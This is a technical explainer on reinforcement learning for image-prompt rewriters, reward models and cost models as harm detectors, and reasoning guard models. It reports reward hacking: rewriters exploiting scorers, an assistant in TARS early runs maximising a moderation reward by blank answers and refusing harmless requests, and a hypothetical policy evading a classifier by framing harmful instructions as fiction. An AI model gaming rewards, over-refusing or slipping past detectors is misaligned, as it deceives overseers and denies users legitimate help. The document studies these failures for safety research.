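If two rewrites are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, the ideal policy with Promptist's β of 0.2 would choose the better one about 1.6 times as often, so both would remain in use. PPO still lost variety, probably because it learns only from rewrites the policy already produces, and each update makes the most frequent ones more common.

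PAG uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to target the distribution in the formula. A GFlowNet is trained to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward, which here is the whole right-hand side of the formula. A second network estimates the total reward of all the ways to finish a partly written prompt. If that total is 10, and the versions that continue with "photo" account for 4, the policy should choose "photo" 40% of the time. The loss penalises departures from these proportions at every word.

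In a basic GFlowNet, variety still fell during training, and a growing share of the neurons hardly responded to any input. In response, the team periodically reset the last layer of the second network, trained more often on earlier rewrites that had scored well, and gave the policy feedback on unfinished prompts. With all three changes, the reward on COCO captions was 0.88. It fell to 0.70 without the resets, 0.30 without the extra training on high-scoring rewrites, and 0.56 without the feedback on unfinished prompts.

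PAG leads in the table partly because each figure is the average of the best scores among 16 rewrites, which favors a system that makes 16 different attempts over one that repeats itself. A user who wants only one rewrite may see less benefit. PAG's advantage in variety was also much smaller for images than for prompts. On COCO captions, its variety score for text was more than four times Promptist's, but for images it was only 0.21, compared with 0.19.

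Variety may matter more when the image model changes. On the short prompts, PAG scored 0.95 and Promptist 0.73 with Stable Diffusion 3, which neither rewriter had used in training. The supervised model scored 0.77, so Promptist's PPO training had added nothing that transferred to the new image model.

### Remedies and their limits

The KL penalty helps only if the reference model writes good prompts. Promptist's reference model had learned from Lexica prompts full of artists' names, so adding another name barely increased the penalty. Yun and colleagues tried penalty weights (β) from 0.01 to 0.2 for PAG and found little difference, except that the smallest value reduced variety. Later systems use much weaker penalties. PromptLoop sets β to 0.005 with a single reward and to 0 with a combined one.

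A relevance term that compares the image with the user's original prompt addresses drift more directly. Promptist and PAG use the same one, based on CLIP similarity. Kim and colleagues tested both rewriters on 64 prompts that image models find difficult, and had an AI judge check whether each rewrite had removed or contradicted part of the request:

| What the rewrite changed | Promptist | PAG |
|---|---|---|
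| Style | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| Objects or characters | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| Their attributes | 14.1% | 35.9% |
| Number | 7.8% | 10.9% |
| Relations between them | 12.5% | 31.3% |

PAG produced more variety but lost or altered more than twice as many objects. On short, simple prompts, the judge found few such changes for either system. CLIP similarity summarises the whole image in one number, which may barely change when a detail disappears. The judge was also lenient, since it didn't count added style words unless they conflicted with the request.

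Combining several scorers helps if they have different weaknesses, as HPSv2 and Grounding DINO do, but not with image defects that they all miss. T2I-R1, a training method for Janus-Pro, already combines four scorers, yet adding ArtifactReward raised its realism score on the smaller Janus-Pro model from 0.49 to 0.56.

Lee and Ye tried a combined reward for PromptLoop, adding a reward for suitable length and an AI judge that penalises anything the user didn't request. They also told the rewriter to leave the prompt alone if possible. Accuracy on the GenEval benchmark barely changed, from 0.545 to 0.548, although the ImageReward score rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

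To support their claim that prompts "may act as a buffer against reward hacking", Lee and Ye compare PromptLoop with ReFL, which fine-tunes the image model itself. Both systems trained on ImageReward, and these are their scores with SDXL:

| System | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL alone | 0.72 | 0.2805 | 6.07 | 0.735 |
| With ReFL | 1.01 | 0.2740 | 6.29 | 0.715 |
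| With PromptLoop | 1.09 | 0.2807 | 6.58 | 0.764 |

ReFL raised its training reward while two of the other three scores fell, as expected from reward hacking. PromptLoop avoided this. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, ReFL improved all four scores and beat PromptLoop on HPSv2. The AI judge's assessments are also weak evidence, because the judge is the same 3-billion-parameter model that Lee and Ye trained as the rewriter. Their claim is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one image model and their own reading of sample images.

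Kim and colleagues' system, RATTPO, searches for a good prompt each time a user makes a request instead of training a rewriter, so it can work with a scorer that its designers have never seen. It first paraphrases the request eight times and scores images from each version. A language model then compares the best and worst prompts so far and writes four guesses about what raises the score, such as more specific lighting. It writes two new prompts based on each guess, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

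The current version of the paper uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model and SDXL-Turbo as the image model. With these models, RATTPO raised the ImageReward score from 0.81 to 1.19. Promptist reached 1.09 and PAG 1.02, but each had only 16 attempts and neither had trained on ImageReward. RATTPO also adapted to individual tastes. Using a model that predicts one person's preferences, it raised that person's predicted score by 0.197 and other people's by only 0.021.

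The judge found no lost or contradicted details in RATTPO's prompts or in simple paraphrases by the same language model, so the details probably survived because a capable model was instructed to preserve the meaning. RATTPO can still add a great deal. It turned "A car drives on a road" into a description of a cream-coloured classic car in the Mediterranean countryside, with olive trees and lavender fields.

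Searching for prompts at the time of use prevents reward exploits from building up over a long training run, but it doesn't fix flaws in the scorer. RATTPO searches for whatever raises the score, which could include exploiting one of those flaws. It also takes a lot of computation, because each of its 160 prompts needs ten images, or up to 1,600 images for one request.

### Testing beyond the training reward

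A rewriter tested with its own training reward will look good whether it has improved the images or exploited the scorer, so a scorer not used in training gives better evidence. For example, RATTPO optimised a score based on an AI model's answers to questions about the image, and gained 0.175. When a different AI model answered the same questions, the gain was 0.131, about a quarter smaller.

Independent scorers can share the same faults. HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP. Hong and colleagues tested eight existing scorers on flawed images, and none exceeded 68% accuracy. Lee and Ye thought a human viewer could see reward exploitation in ReFL's images, even though common automatic measures didn't clearly show it.

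By this standard, the evidence for image rewriters varies widely. Yun and colleagues scored each version of PAG with the reward it was trained on and reported no human ratings. *PromptEnhancer* evaluated its rewriter on a benchmark built around the same 24 points as its reward. NeuroPrompts, PromptLoop, RATTPO and Chen and colleagues' rewriter all have results from scorers that were not used in training, but none from human raters.

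The problem is smaller for language tasks with known answers. PRewrite also trained and tested on the same measure, but it measured whether answers were correct, which is what the user wants. TAPR's results on summaries are more doubtful because the same AI judge scored the summaries in both training and testing.

Promptist, PRIP and the self-rewarding system are the only image rewriters with reported human comparisons of the final images. PRIP's comparisons are the most useful because they cover 120 prompts, a rival rewriter and a second image model. The other two studies asked people which picture they found more pleasing, and people could easily answer that without noticing that an image left out something in the prompt, such as a garbage bag.

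## Using a reward model itself as a detector

A developer who has trained an assistant with RLHF already has a reward model that scores responses, and harmful responses tend to get low scores. The easiest detector to build would reuse this model and flag every response that scores below some cutoff.

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) uses an off-the-shelf reward model to detect harmful responses from a small language model. Scores ranged from about −10 to +3, and any response below −3 counted as harmful. The researchers chose this cutoff after seeing that harmful responses scored below −4 and harmless ones mostly scored between −2 and +1. A different reward model would need a different cutoff. A low score could also mean that a response was useless but harmless, since both kinds of response could score low.

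### Scores without a zero point

The cutoff had to come from outside because preference scores have no natural zero point. They may not be comparable across prompts either. People normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged:

sigmoid( [r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] ) = sigmoid( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

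The constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Suppose one user asks how to remove a wasp nest and another asks how to break into a neighbour's house. Here are invented scores from two reward models:

| Prompt | Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasp nest | Careful instructions | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Wasp nest | A short, correct tip | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Break-in | Refusal | 0.5 | 2.5 |
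| Break-in | Instructions | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Model 2 gives the same scores as model 1, minus 3 for answers to the first prompt and plus 2 for answers to the second. Both models predict that 73% of people would prefer the careful instructions to the short tip, and that 88% would prefer the refusal to the burglary instructions, so their Bradley-Terry loss is the same. But with a cutoff of 0, model 1 flags only the burglary instructions, while model 2 flags both harmless answers about wasps and not the burglary instructions. Any cutoff that makes model 2 flag the burglary instructions also makes it flag both harmless answers, because it gives them lower scores.

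None of this hurts ordinary RLHF, because the policy chooses among responses to one prompt, and adding the same constant to all their scores doesn't change which is best.

In real reward models, these constants aren't random. One network scores every prompt, so similar prompts tend to get similar constants, which is probably why a hand-picked cutoff can work on a small test. How far this holds depends on the training data. As *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, if people compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the scores give no sound basis for comparing a poem with a program.

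*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer for safety filtering, which converts the reward score into a probability. Developers could fit this layer on labelled responses. If its only input is the score, and it always maps higher scores to higher probabilities of safety, it keeps the responses in the same order. It could give model 2 a sensible cutoff on average but would still rate the burglary instructions as safer than the advice about wasps.

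Comparing responses to different prompts would help with the ordering, because it would fix the separate constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt, and argues that mixed pairs can improve the annotations because the two responses tend to differ more in quality. One constant for the whole scale would remain free, so someone would still have to choose the score at which a response counts as unsafe.

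A reward model may also have learned the wrong preference for detecting unsafe outputs, since its developers may have told labellers to put helpfulness first, as InstructGPT's did. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several reward models on harmful queries. Two ranked full compliance as the best response whatever the user's motive, and others ranked it lower.

### The cost model in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set the missing zero point between safe and unsafe scores by collecting safety labels as well as rankings. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They also ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a cost model, C, whose score rises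 with harm.

For a pair in which the crowdworkers judged y₁ more harmful than y₂, the loss is:

−log sigmoid( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log sigmoid( s₁ × C(x, y₁) ) − log sigmoid( s₂ × C(x, y₂) )

Here s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs.

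Suppose the cost model gives the burglary instructions 1.5 and the refusal −0.5. The three terms are about 0.13, 0.20 and 0.47, for a total of 0.80. If both costs rise by 2, the comparison term stays at 0.13, but the refusal now has a cost of 1.5 despite its "safe" label, and its term rises to 1.70. The total rises to 1.86, so training pushes the costs back down, which the comparison term alone would not do.

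Dai and colleagues also interpret the labels as comparisons, between each response y and an imagined response y₀ that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labelling y as unsafe amounts to judging it more harmful than y₀, which has a Bradley-Terry probability of sigmoid(C(x, y) − 0). Labelling y as safe amounts to judging y₀ more harmful, with probability sigmoid(0 − C(x, y)). Nobody has to write y₀, because only its cost enters the formula. That cost is 0 for every prompt, which also puts the scores for different prompts on a common scale.

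The team repeated the whole process three times. In each round it trained the assistant, collected new responses from it, had people judge them and trained new models. A "unified" cost model, used for evaluation, learned from all three rounds:

| Accuracy of the cost model on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is more harmful | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
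| Whether a response is safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

From the second round on, the team added prompts from red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful responses. Harder test data may explain the drop from 95.6%. Accuracy on pairs looks less modest given that the crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time.

Dai and colleagues wanted the cost for training, although its sign also works as a detector. Their version of PPO maximises helpfulness while trying to keep the average cost below a limit. The algorithm increases the weight on cost when the average is too high, and reduces it when the assistant is safe enough so that helpfulness can improve. The limit is meaningful only if a cost of zero separates safe responses from harmful ones. After three rounds, the share of responses to the team's test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful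 had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%.

In a further experiment, the team used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. A classifier trained only on labels is not directly taught to rank unsafe responses by how bad they are. Labels enabled the cost model to detect unsafe responses, but it also learned from comparisons which of two bad responses is worse, and this seems to have made it a better training signal.

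### Severity levels and a separate guard

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) expanded this kind of data to 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, labelled jointly by people and AI. The labels cover three levels of severity and 19 categories of harm, such as animal abuse and threats to national security. Minor harm is brief and can be resolved without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires a response from authorities or professionals. Severe harm tends to affect whole groups, lasts a long time and requires a national or international response.

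The team trained a cost model on the new data for RLHF, but for filtering it trained a separate moderation model on the labels. On the team's own test data, the moderation model compared with existing tools as follows. Recall is the share of unsafe pairs that a tool flagged, and the last column is the share of safe pairs that it flagged by mistake:

| Tool | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
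| PKU-SafeRLHF moderation model | 93% | 94% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 88% | 87% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 78% | 59% | 5.5% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 53% | 11% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 53% | 5% | 0.2% |

The comparison favours the new model because it learned the same definitions of harm that the test used. OpenAI's tool covered five main categories at the time, and much of what the team called unsafe fell outside them.

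*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to conversations about images and trains a separate moderation model on safety labels and severity levels. The model distinguished safe from unsafe content with 78% accuracy. Severity was harder to judge: the model assigned the right level to 85% of moderate cases but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones. An operator could use these levels to warn users about minor problems and block severe ones, but at this accuracy many cases would be handled wrongly.

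### Reward models against guard models

Few studies directly test reward models against dedicated guard models. The most useful test is in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026), which presents CSRM, a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

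CSRM is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the reward comes from the probabilities of the two words. Like the Safe RLHF cost model, it learns from labels and comparisons, including 83,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF data. Most of its comparisons, however, judge one response under a strict policy and a lenient one, and CSRM learns which policy makes the response count as safer. A language model wrote these policies. The team kept a pair of policies only if a statistical test showed that the strict one reliably flagged everything the lenient one flagged.

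The team also created new labelled examples by having a reasoning model invent two policy categories for each conversation, one that would make the response unsafe and one that would make it safe. These additions brought the labelled data to about 640,000 examples.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged responses that really are unsafe. A perfect detector scores 1. CSRM had trained on other examples from the first two datasets but on none from the last two:

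| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRM | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.758 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.839 | 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.131 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 0.803 | 0.951 | 0.869 | 0.382 |
| OSS-Safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.859 | 0.664 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 0.836 | 0.793 | 0.782 | 0.731 |

CSRM matched or beat every guard model in the table. A general reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, scored higher than CSRM on BeaverTails, at 0.931. The gaps on DynaBench reflect how well a model follows unfamiliar policies, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were trained on fixed ones. CoSApien has only 200 prompts, so small differences there mean little.

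These scores also depend heavily on the test set-up, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers. *RealGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 67.7% for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails responses, far below Jiang and colleagues' 83.9%. On Safe RLHF responses, *RealGuard* reports 44.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 64.1% for WildGuard, another guard model.

CSRM's success doesn't show that preferences make a good detector, because the team also trained versions with parts of the data removed. The baseline used neither the invented categories nor the strict-and-lenient comparisons:

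| Training data | F1 on CoSApien | F1 on DynaBench | Accuracy at ranking Safe RLHF pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.824 | 0.668 | 66.1% |
| With strict-and-lenient comparisons | 0.815 | 0.692 | 76.6% |
| With comparisons and invented categories | 0.946 | 0.758 | 76.3% |

Training on the comparisons enabled CSRM to rank responses but barely changed how well it detected unsafe ones under new policies. Most of the improvement in detection came from training on labelled examples of invented categories. The guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were instead weak at ranking, and picked the safer response in only about 59% of the Safe RLHF pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

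CSRM's other advantage was calibration. If a well-calibrated detector gives a group of responses an 80% chance of being unsafe, about 80% of them should be. On CoSApien, CSRM's calibration error was 0.076, compared with 0.156 to 0.196 for the guard models in the table. Guard models also differ from one another in calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports almost identical overall F1 scores for its own LLaDA-Guard (84.9) and for WildGuard (84.8), but LLaDA-Guard's probabilities were more reliable. WildGuard was also wrong on 23% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

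An operator who wants to block fewer harmless requests has to move the detector's cutoff, and reliable probabilities make the effect easier to predict. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reliable probabilities also make a better reward. Guard models tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which would leave a policy with few intermediate rewards to learn from.

### A detector's score as the reward

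A detector can also supply the reward. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*) used one this way in TARS, a method for training an assistant to reason about a request before answering it. Developers also train guard models by reinforcement learning, but TARS trains the assistant itself. The starting model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 1,000 harmful prompts. This supervised training was short and gentle, which kept the model's answers varied.

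The GRPO stage used 2,000 prompts, which the team had sorted into harmful and harmless in advance. The harmless group included requests that only look dangerous. For harmful prompts, the reward came from OpenAI's Moderation API. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm. TARS takes the highest category score, m, for the assistant's answer:

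reward for a harmful prompt = 1 if m < 0.1, otherwise 1 − m

An answer with a highest score of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.6. Answers that score 0.09 and 0.001 both get a reward of 1, so the policy can explore different safe answers.

For harmless prompts, TARS takes the reward from GRM, a general reward model trained on preferences, and passes the score through a sigmoid to bring it between 0 and 1. GRM's scores have no fixed zero point, but this matters little here because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. The rewards for harmless and harmful prompts both drop to 0 if the reasoning lacks the right opening and closing markers.

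The team split the reward because a moderation score alone is easy to exploit. An assistant asked how to make a Molotov cocktail can get the maximum score by saying "I'm sorry", remarking that cocktails are sweet, or leaving the answer blank. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum while the responses got shorter. The assistant stopped reasoning and began to refuse harmless requests too. The team then added harmless prompts, for which GRM rewarded useful answers, so constant refusal earned less reward.

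Raising the share of harmful prompts in the training mixture from 10% to 90% made the assistant safer, but it also refused more often. At any level of refusal, TARS was safer than models trained from the same starting point with more supervised fine-tuning, with DPO or with reinforcement learning without reasoning. Under PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewords a harmful request, TARS resisted 94.5% of the time when its reasoning had the correct format, compared with 73.0% for the supervised model. A separate classifier judged these answers, so the result doesn't depend on the Moderation API used to train the assistant.

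Using GRM as the reward for harmful prompts produced about the same balance between safety and refusal, but over a narrower range, so developers had less room to choose a stricter assistant. GRM had evidently learned something about safety from preferences.

### When the policy trains against the detector

A detector's accuracy is measured on a particular collection of text, and it can fall when reinforcement learning changes what the assistant writes. Suppose an assistant writes 200 harmful responses and a classifier catches 190 of them, for a recall of 95%. The ten it misses are instructions presented as fiction. If the classifier then supplies the reward, training makes responses like the 190 rare because they get low rewards. Responses like the ten get rewards as high as harmless ones, so training doesn't discourage them. If the assistant later writes 50 harmful responses and 45 are presented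 as fiction, the same classifier may catch only five, or 10%.

The low recall of OpenAI's tool in the PKU-SafeRLHF test gives some reason to worry about TARS, although the test relied on whether the tool flagged a response, while TARS uses the tool's scores and starts deducting at 0.1. A harmful answer that scores below 0.1 in every category still earns the maximum reward.

Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, examine a related problem in systems where a filter checks every answer before the user sees it. A common approach is to train the assistant to avoid being filtered. They argue that this pushes answers to just inside the filter's cutoff, where it makes the most mistakes in both directions. Their alternative adds a bonus for distance from the cutoff:

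reward = usefulness + |t − 0.5|

Here t is the filter's estimate of whether the answer is unsafe, and a separate reward model scores usefulness. Clearly safe answers get the bonus, and so do clearly unsafe ones, because the filter can easily block them, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

For all four assistants tested with Llama Guard 2 as the filter, GPT-4.1 rated the complete system's output as less harmful than the output of the untrained assistant behind the same filter. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the average harm score fell from 0.19 to 0.04, with no loss of helpfulness. Because the baseline assistants were untrained, this result supports the remedy more directly than it supports the claim about ordinary safety training. The bonus also relies on the assumption that answers far from the cutoff are easy to classify, so a harmful answer that the filter classifies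 as safe with high confidence gets nearly the full bonus.

Jiang and colleagues also used CSRM as a reward, multiplying its score by a helpfulness score. Across five sets of safety rules, assistants trained with CSRM got a better combined score than those trained with Llama Guard 3 or the original Llama 3.1 8B as the reward, mostly because they were more helpful. The researchers did not specifically test for reward hacking and left long training runs against CSRM to future work.

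Safe RLHF addresses this problem by updating the cost model between rounds of training. After each round, crowdworkers judged responses from the newly trained assistant, and the next cost model learned from those judgements. If the assistant had found a kind of harm that the old cost model missed, people could label it before training resumed. Every round needs fresh human labels, though, and Dai and colleagues list the cost of labelling among their method's limitations.

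## Training guard models that reason before they label

Guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard learned to label text through supervised fine-tuning. Since early 2025, researchers have also trained guard models that write their reasoning before giving a label, and have used reinforcement learning or DPO to improve them.

A guard model typically checks each conversation twice. It first reads the user's prompt and blocks it if it breaks a safety policy. If the prompt passes, the assistant answers, and the guard model reads the prompt and answer together before the user sees the answer. In each check, a reasoning guard model writes a few steps of analysis and then a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

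### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 responses, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 120 responses, 80 correctly and 40 by mistake, and misses the other 20 harmful ones.

- Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80 / 120, or about 0.67.
- Recall, the share of harmful responses flagged, is 80 / 100, or 0.80.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.73.

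F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high score here by flagging everything. That would give a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can be misleading when harm is rare. The guard model above is 94% accurate, but a model that never flags anything would still be 90% accurate, with an F1 of 0. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's moderation tool on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, about 7% of them toxic. The tool was 93.6% accurate, but its F1 was only 0.25.

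F1 also depends on the share of harmful responses in the test set. If 500 of the 1,000 responses were harmful and the guard model's error rates stayed the same, its F1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.87. F1 scores from different test sets therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Imitation, then hard examples

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to add reasoning to existing datasets, which had only labels. GPT-4o received a prompt, a response and the correct labels, and wrote steps that led to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 steps in total. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters then learned by supervised fine-tuning to write both the reasoning and the labels. The trained models label the prompt, the response and whether the assistant refused.

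The second stage uses DPO on examples that are hard for the fine-tuned model. The model labels each training example several times, with enough randomness for its reasoning to vary, and an example counts as hard if some of the labels are right and others wrong. The team also trained three more models on different parts of the data and added the examples that were hard for those models.

For every hard example, a program picks one correct output and one incorrect output at random. The correct one, with its reasoning, becomes the preferred half of a DPO pair, and the incorrect one becomes the rejected half. The DPO loss for each pair is then multiplied by a weight:

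weight = 1 + Norm(number of wrong outputs − number of right outputs)

Norm scales the difference to between −0.2 and 0.2, so an example's weight can be as high as 1.2 if the model usually gets it wrong and as low as 0.8 if it usually gets it right.

GRPO would also learn from these mixed examples, but it would keep generating new outputs during training, whereas GuardReasoner's pairs all come from models trained before DPO begins.

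Liu and colleagues report that GuardReasoner 8B beat GPT-4o by 5.74% and Llama Guard 3 8B by 20.84% in average F1. GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The detailed scores are 84.1 for GuardReasoner, 78.6 for GPT-4o and 63.3 for Llama Guard 3, so the lead over GPT-4o is about 5.5 points, slightly below the reported figure.

More than half of GuardReasoner's lead over Llama Guard 3 comes from detecting refusals, where GuardReasoner scored 90.0 and Llama Guard 3 scored 56.3. GuardReasoner also led GPT-4o, but GPT-4o declined to process about 37% of the requests, at least without the chain-of-thought prompt, and the team counted such cases as "harmful" or "refusal". WildGuard, which was built for all three tasks and writes no reasoning, averaged 82.0, only about 2 points behind GuardReasoner.

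The team's ablation, a test that adds or removes one part of the method at a time, shows what each stage contributed to average F1:

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, from WildGuard's data | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, from all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Then DPO on the model's own hard examples | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
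| Then DPO on hard examples from all the models | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Training on GPT-4o's reasoning added roughly 4 to 8 points over the better of the two label-only models. DPO added 0.7 to 1 point.

### Reinforcement learning without example reasoning

Zheng and colleagues gave their guard model, RSafe, no reasoning to imitate. They started with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an ordinary chat model, and about 10,000 labelled examples. The instructions list the safety categories and tell the model to reason step by step between two markers, then answer "safe" or "unsafe" in a set format. GRPO trains it with this reward:

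reward = α × format + (1 − α) × label

The format term is 1 if the output has the required structure. The label term is 1 if the structure is right and the label matches the dataset's. The constant α sets how much the format counts.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the model writes four outputs for one prompt. Two have the right structure and label, one has the right structure but the wrong label, and one has the wrong structure. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.525. RSafe, like Dr. GRPO, subtracts this average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are about +0.48, +0.48, −0.43 and −0.53. Like any label reward, this one doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

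The table gives F1 on six test sets. The first three contain prompts and the others contain responses:

| Test set | RSafe without reinforcement learning | RSafe without reasoning | Full RSafe | GuardReasoner 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.728 | 0.708 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.764 | 0.718 |
| Aegis | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.921 | 0.917 |
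| BeaverTails | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.832 | 0.873 |
| XSTest | 0.374 | 0.474 | 0.816 | 0.875 |

Reinforcement learning raised the simple average from 0.70 to 0.82, matching GuardReasoner, which was trained on more than twelve times as many examples. Most of the improvement was on responses. On the OpenAI Moderation prompts, the version without reasoning did best.

These gains aren't comparable with the one point that DPO added to GuardReasoner. RSafe started from a chat model with instructions, so its gains include everything it learned from the labelled data, while GuardReasoner had already been through supervised fine-tuning when DPO began. The results also don't show how well supervised fine-tuning would have worked on RSafe's 10,000 examples.

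Here too, the scores depend on the test set-up. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.89 on Safe RLHF in these tests, which used 16,422 examples, but only 0.44 in GuardReasoner's tests, which used 2,000.

### Policies that the model has not seen

Like the reward model CSRM, RSafe takes a written safety policy as part of its input. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, someone asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. A guard model trained on a fixed list covering violence and weapons might label this safe. An operator who cares about copyright can add a copyright rule to RSafe's policy, and the model then reasons about whether the request breaks that rule.

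They tested this on prompts from WildGuardTest, which played no part in RSafe's training and has its own harm categories. RSafe first used its usual list of 18 categories, then the benchmark's list. These are the F1 scores:

| Guard model | All prompts | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.120 | 0.163 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.482 | 0.595 | 0.314 |
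| Llama Guard 8B | 0.772 | 0.872 | 0.609 |
| RSafe, usual categories | 0.772 | 0.845 | 0.668 |
| RSafe, the benchmark's categories | 0.823 | 0.899 | 0.717 |

With its usual categories, RSafe tied with Llama Guard overall. It was better on adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, but worse on ordinary ones. RSafe improved on both kinds of prompt when it was given the benchmark's categories. It would have been fairer to give Llama Guard the same categories, since it can also accept a custom list.

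The test doesn't show whether reinforcement learning helped RSafe with new categories, because it leaves out the version without that training. Reading the policy may account for much of the result. Zheng and colleagues also point out that operators have to know what they want to block and be able to describe it. A model trained on similar examples still has an advantage. In GuardReasoner's tests, GuardReasoner 8B and WildGuard both scored about 0.89 on WildGuardTest prompts after training on WildGuard's data.

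### Images and a reward for longer reasoning

*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) extended GuardReasoner to images and replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on new outputs. Its guard models start from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Supervised fine-tuning used 123,000 examples covering text, images and the two together, again with reasoning from GPT-4o.

For reinforcement learning, the team had the fine-tuned model try every example four times and kept those it got wrong all four times. The team then joined some examples, so that a harmful text or image might appear beside a harmless one. A joined example counts as harmful if either part is harmful. The final set had 12,000 examples, a fifth of them joined.

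GRPO then trains the model without a KL penalty. The cap on each update starts at 0.2, the usual value in PPO, and shrinks during training.

The model has to label both the prompt and the response. Each correct label is worth half a point, and an output in the wrong format scores 0. If s is this score, the reward is:

reward = (s − 1) / min(length, β)²

Length runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the longest reasoning allowed. The main model has a β of 1, and a cheaper version called Eco has a β of 1/6. An output with both labels right earns 0, the highest possible reward, at any length. The rewards for an output with one of its two labels right are:

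| Length of the reasoning | Main model | Eco |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | −72 | −72 |
| 1/6 | −18 | −18 |
| 1/2 | −2 | −18 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −18 |

The formula never penalizes length, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a balance between accuracy and the amount of reasoning. It reduces the penalty for mistakes when the reasoning is longer, to encourage the model to think more about cases it gets wrong. For Eco, the penalty stops shrinking at one-sixth of the maximum length. In a group where every output makes the same mistake, GRPO will reinforce the longer ones even though they are no more accurate, so the model could raise its reward by padding its reasoning. During training, the main 7B model did write longer outputs as its reward rose, while Eco's output length soon levelled off.

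Eco generated modestly fewer tokens per output than the main 7B model (180 versus 208), and its average F1 was lower (77.2 versus 78.3).

In the team's ablation, supervised training with reasoning scored higher than supervised training without it, and the full model with reinforcement learning scored highest. Removing the joined examples, the shrinking cap or the length term lowered the score. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can still help after supervised training, although the tests cover only these two models.

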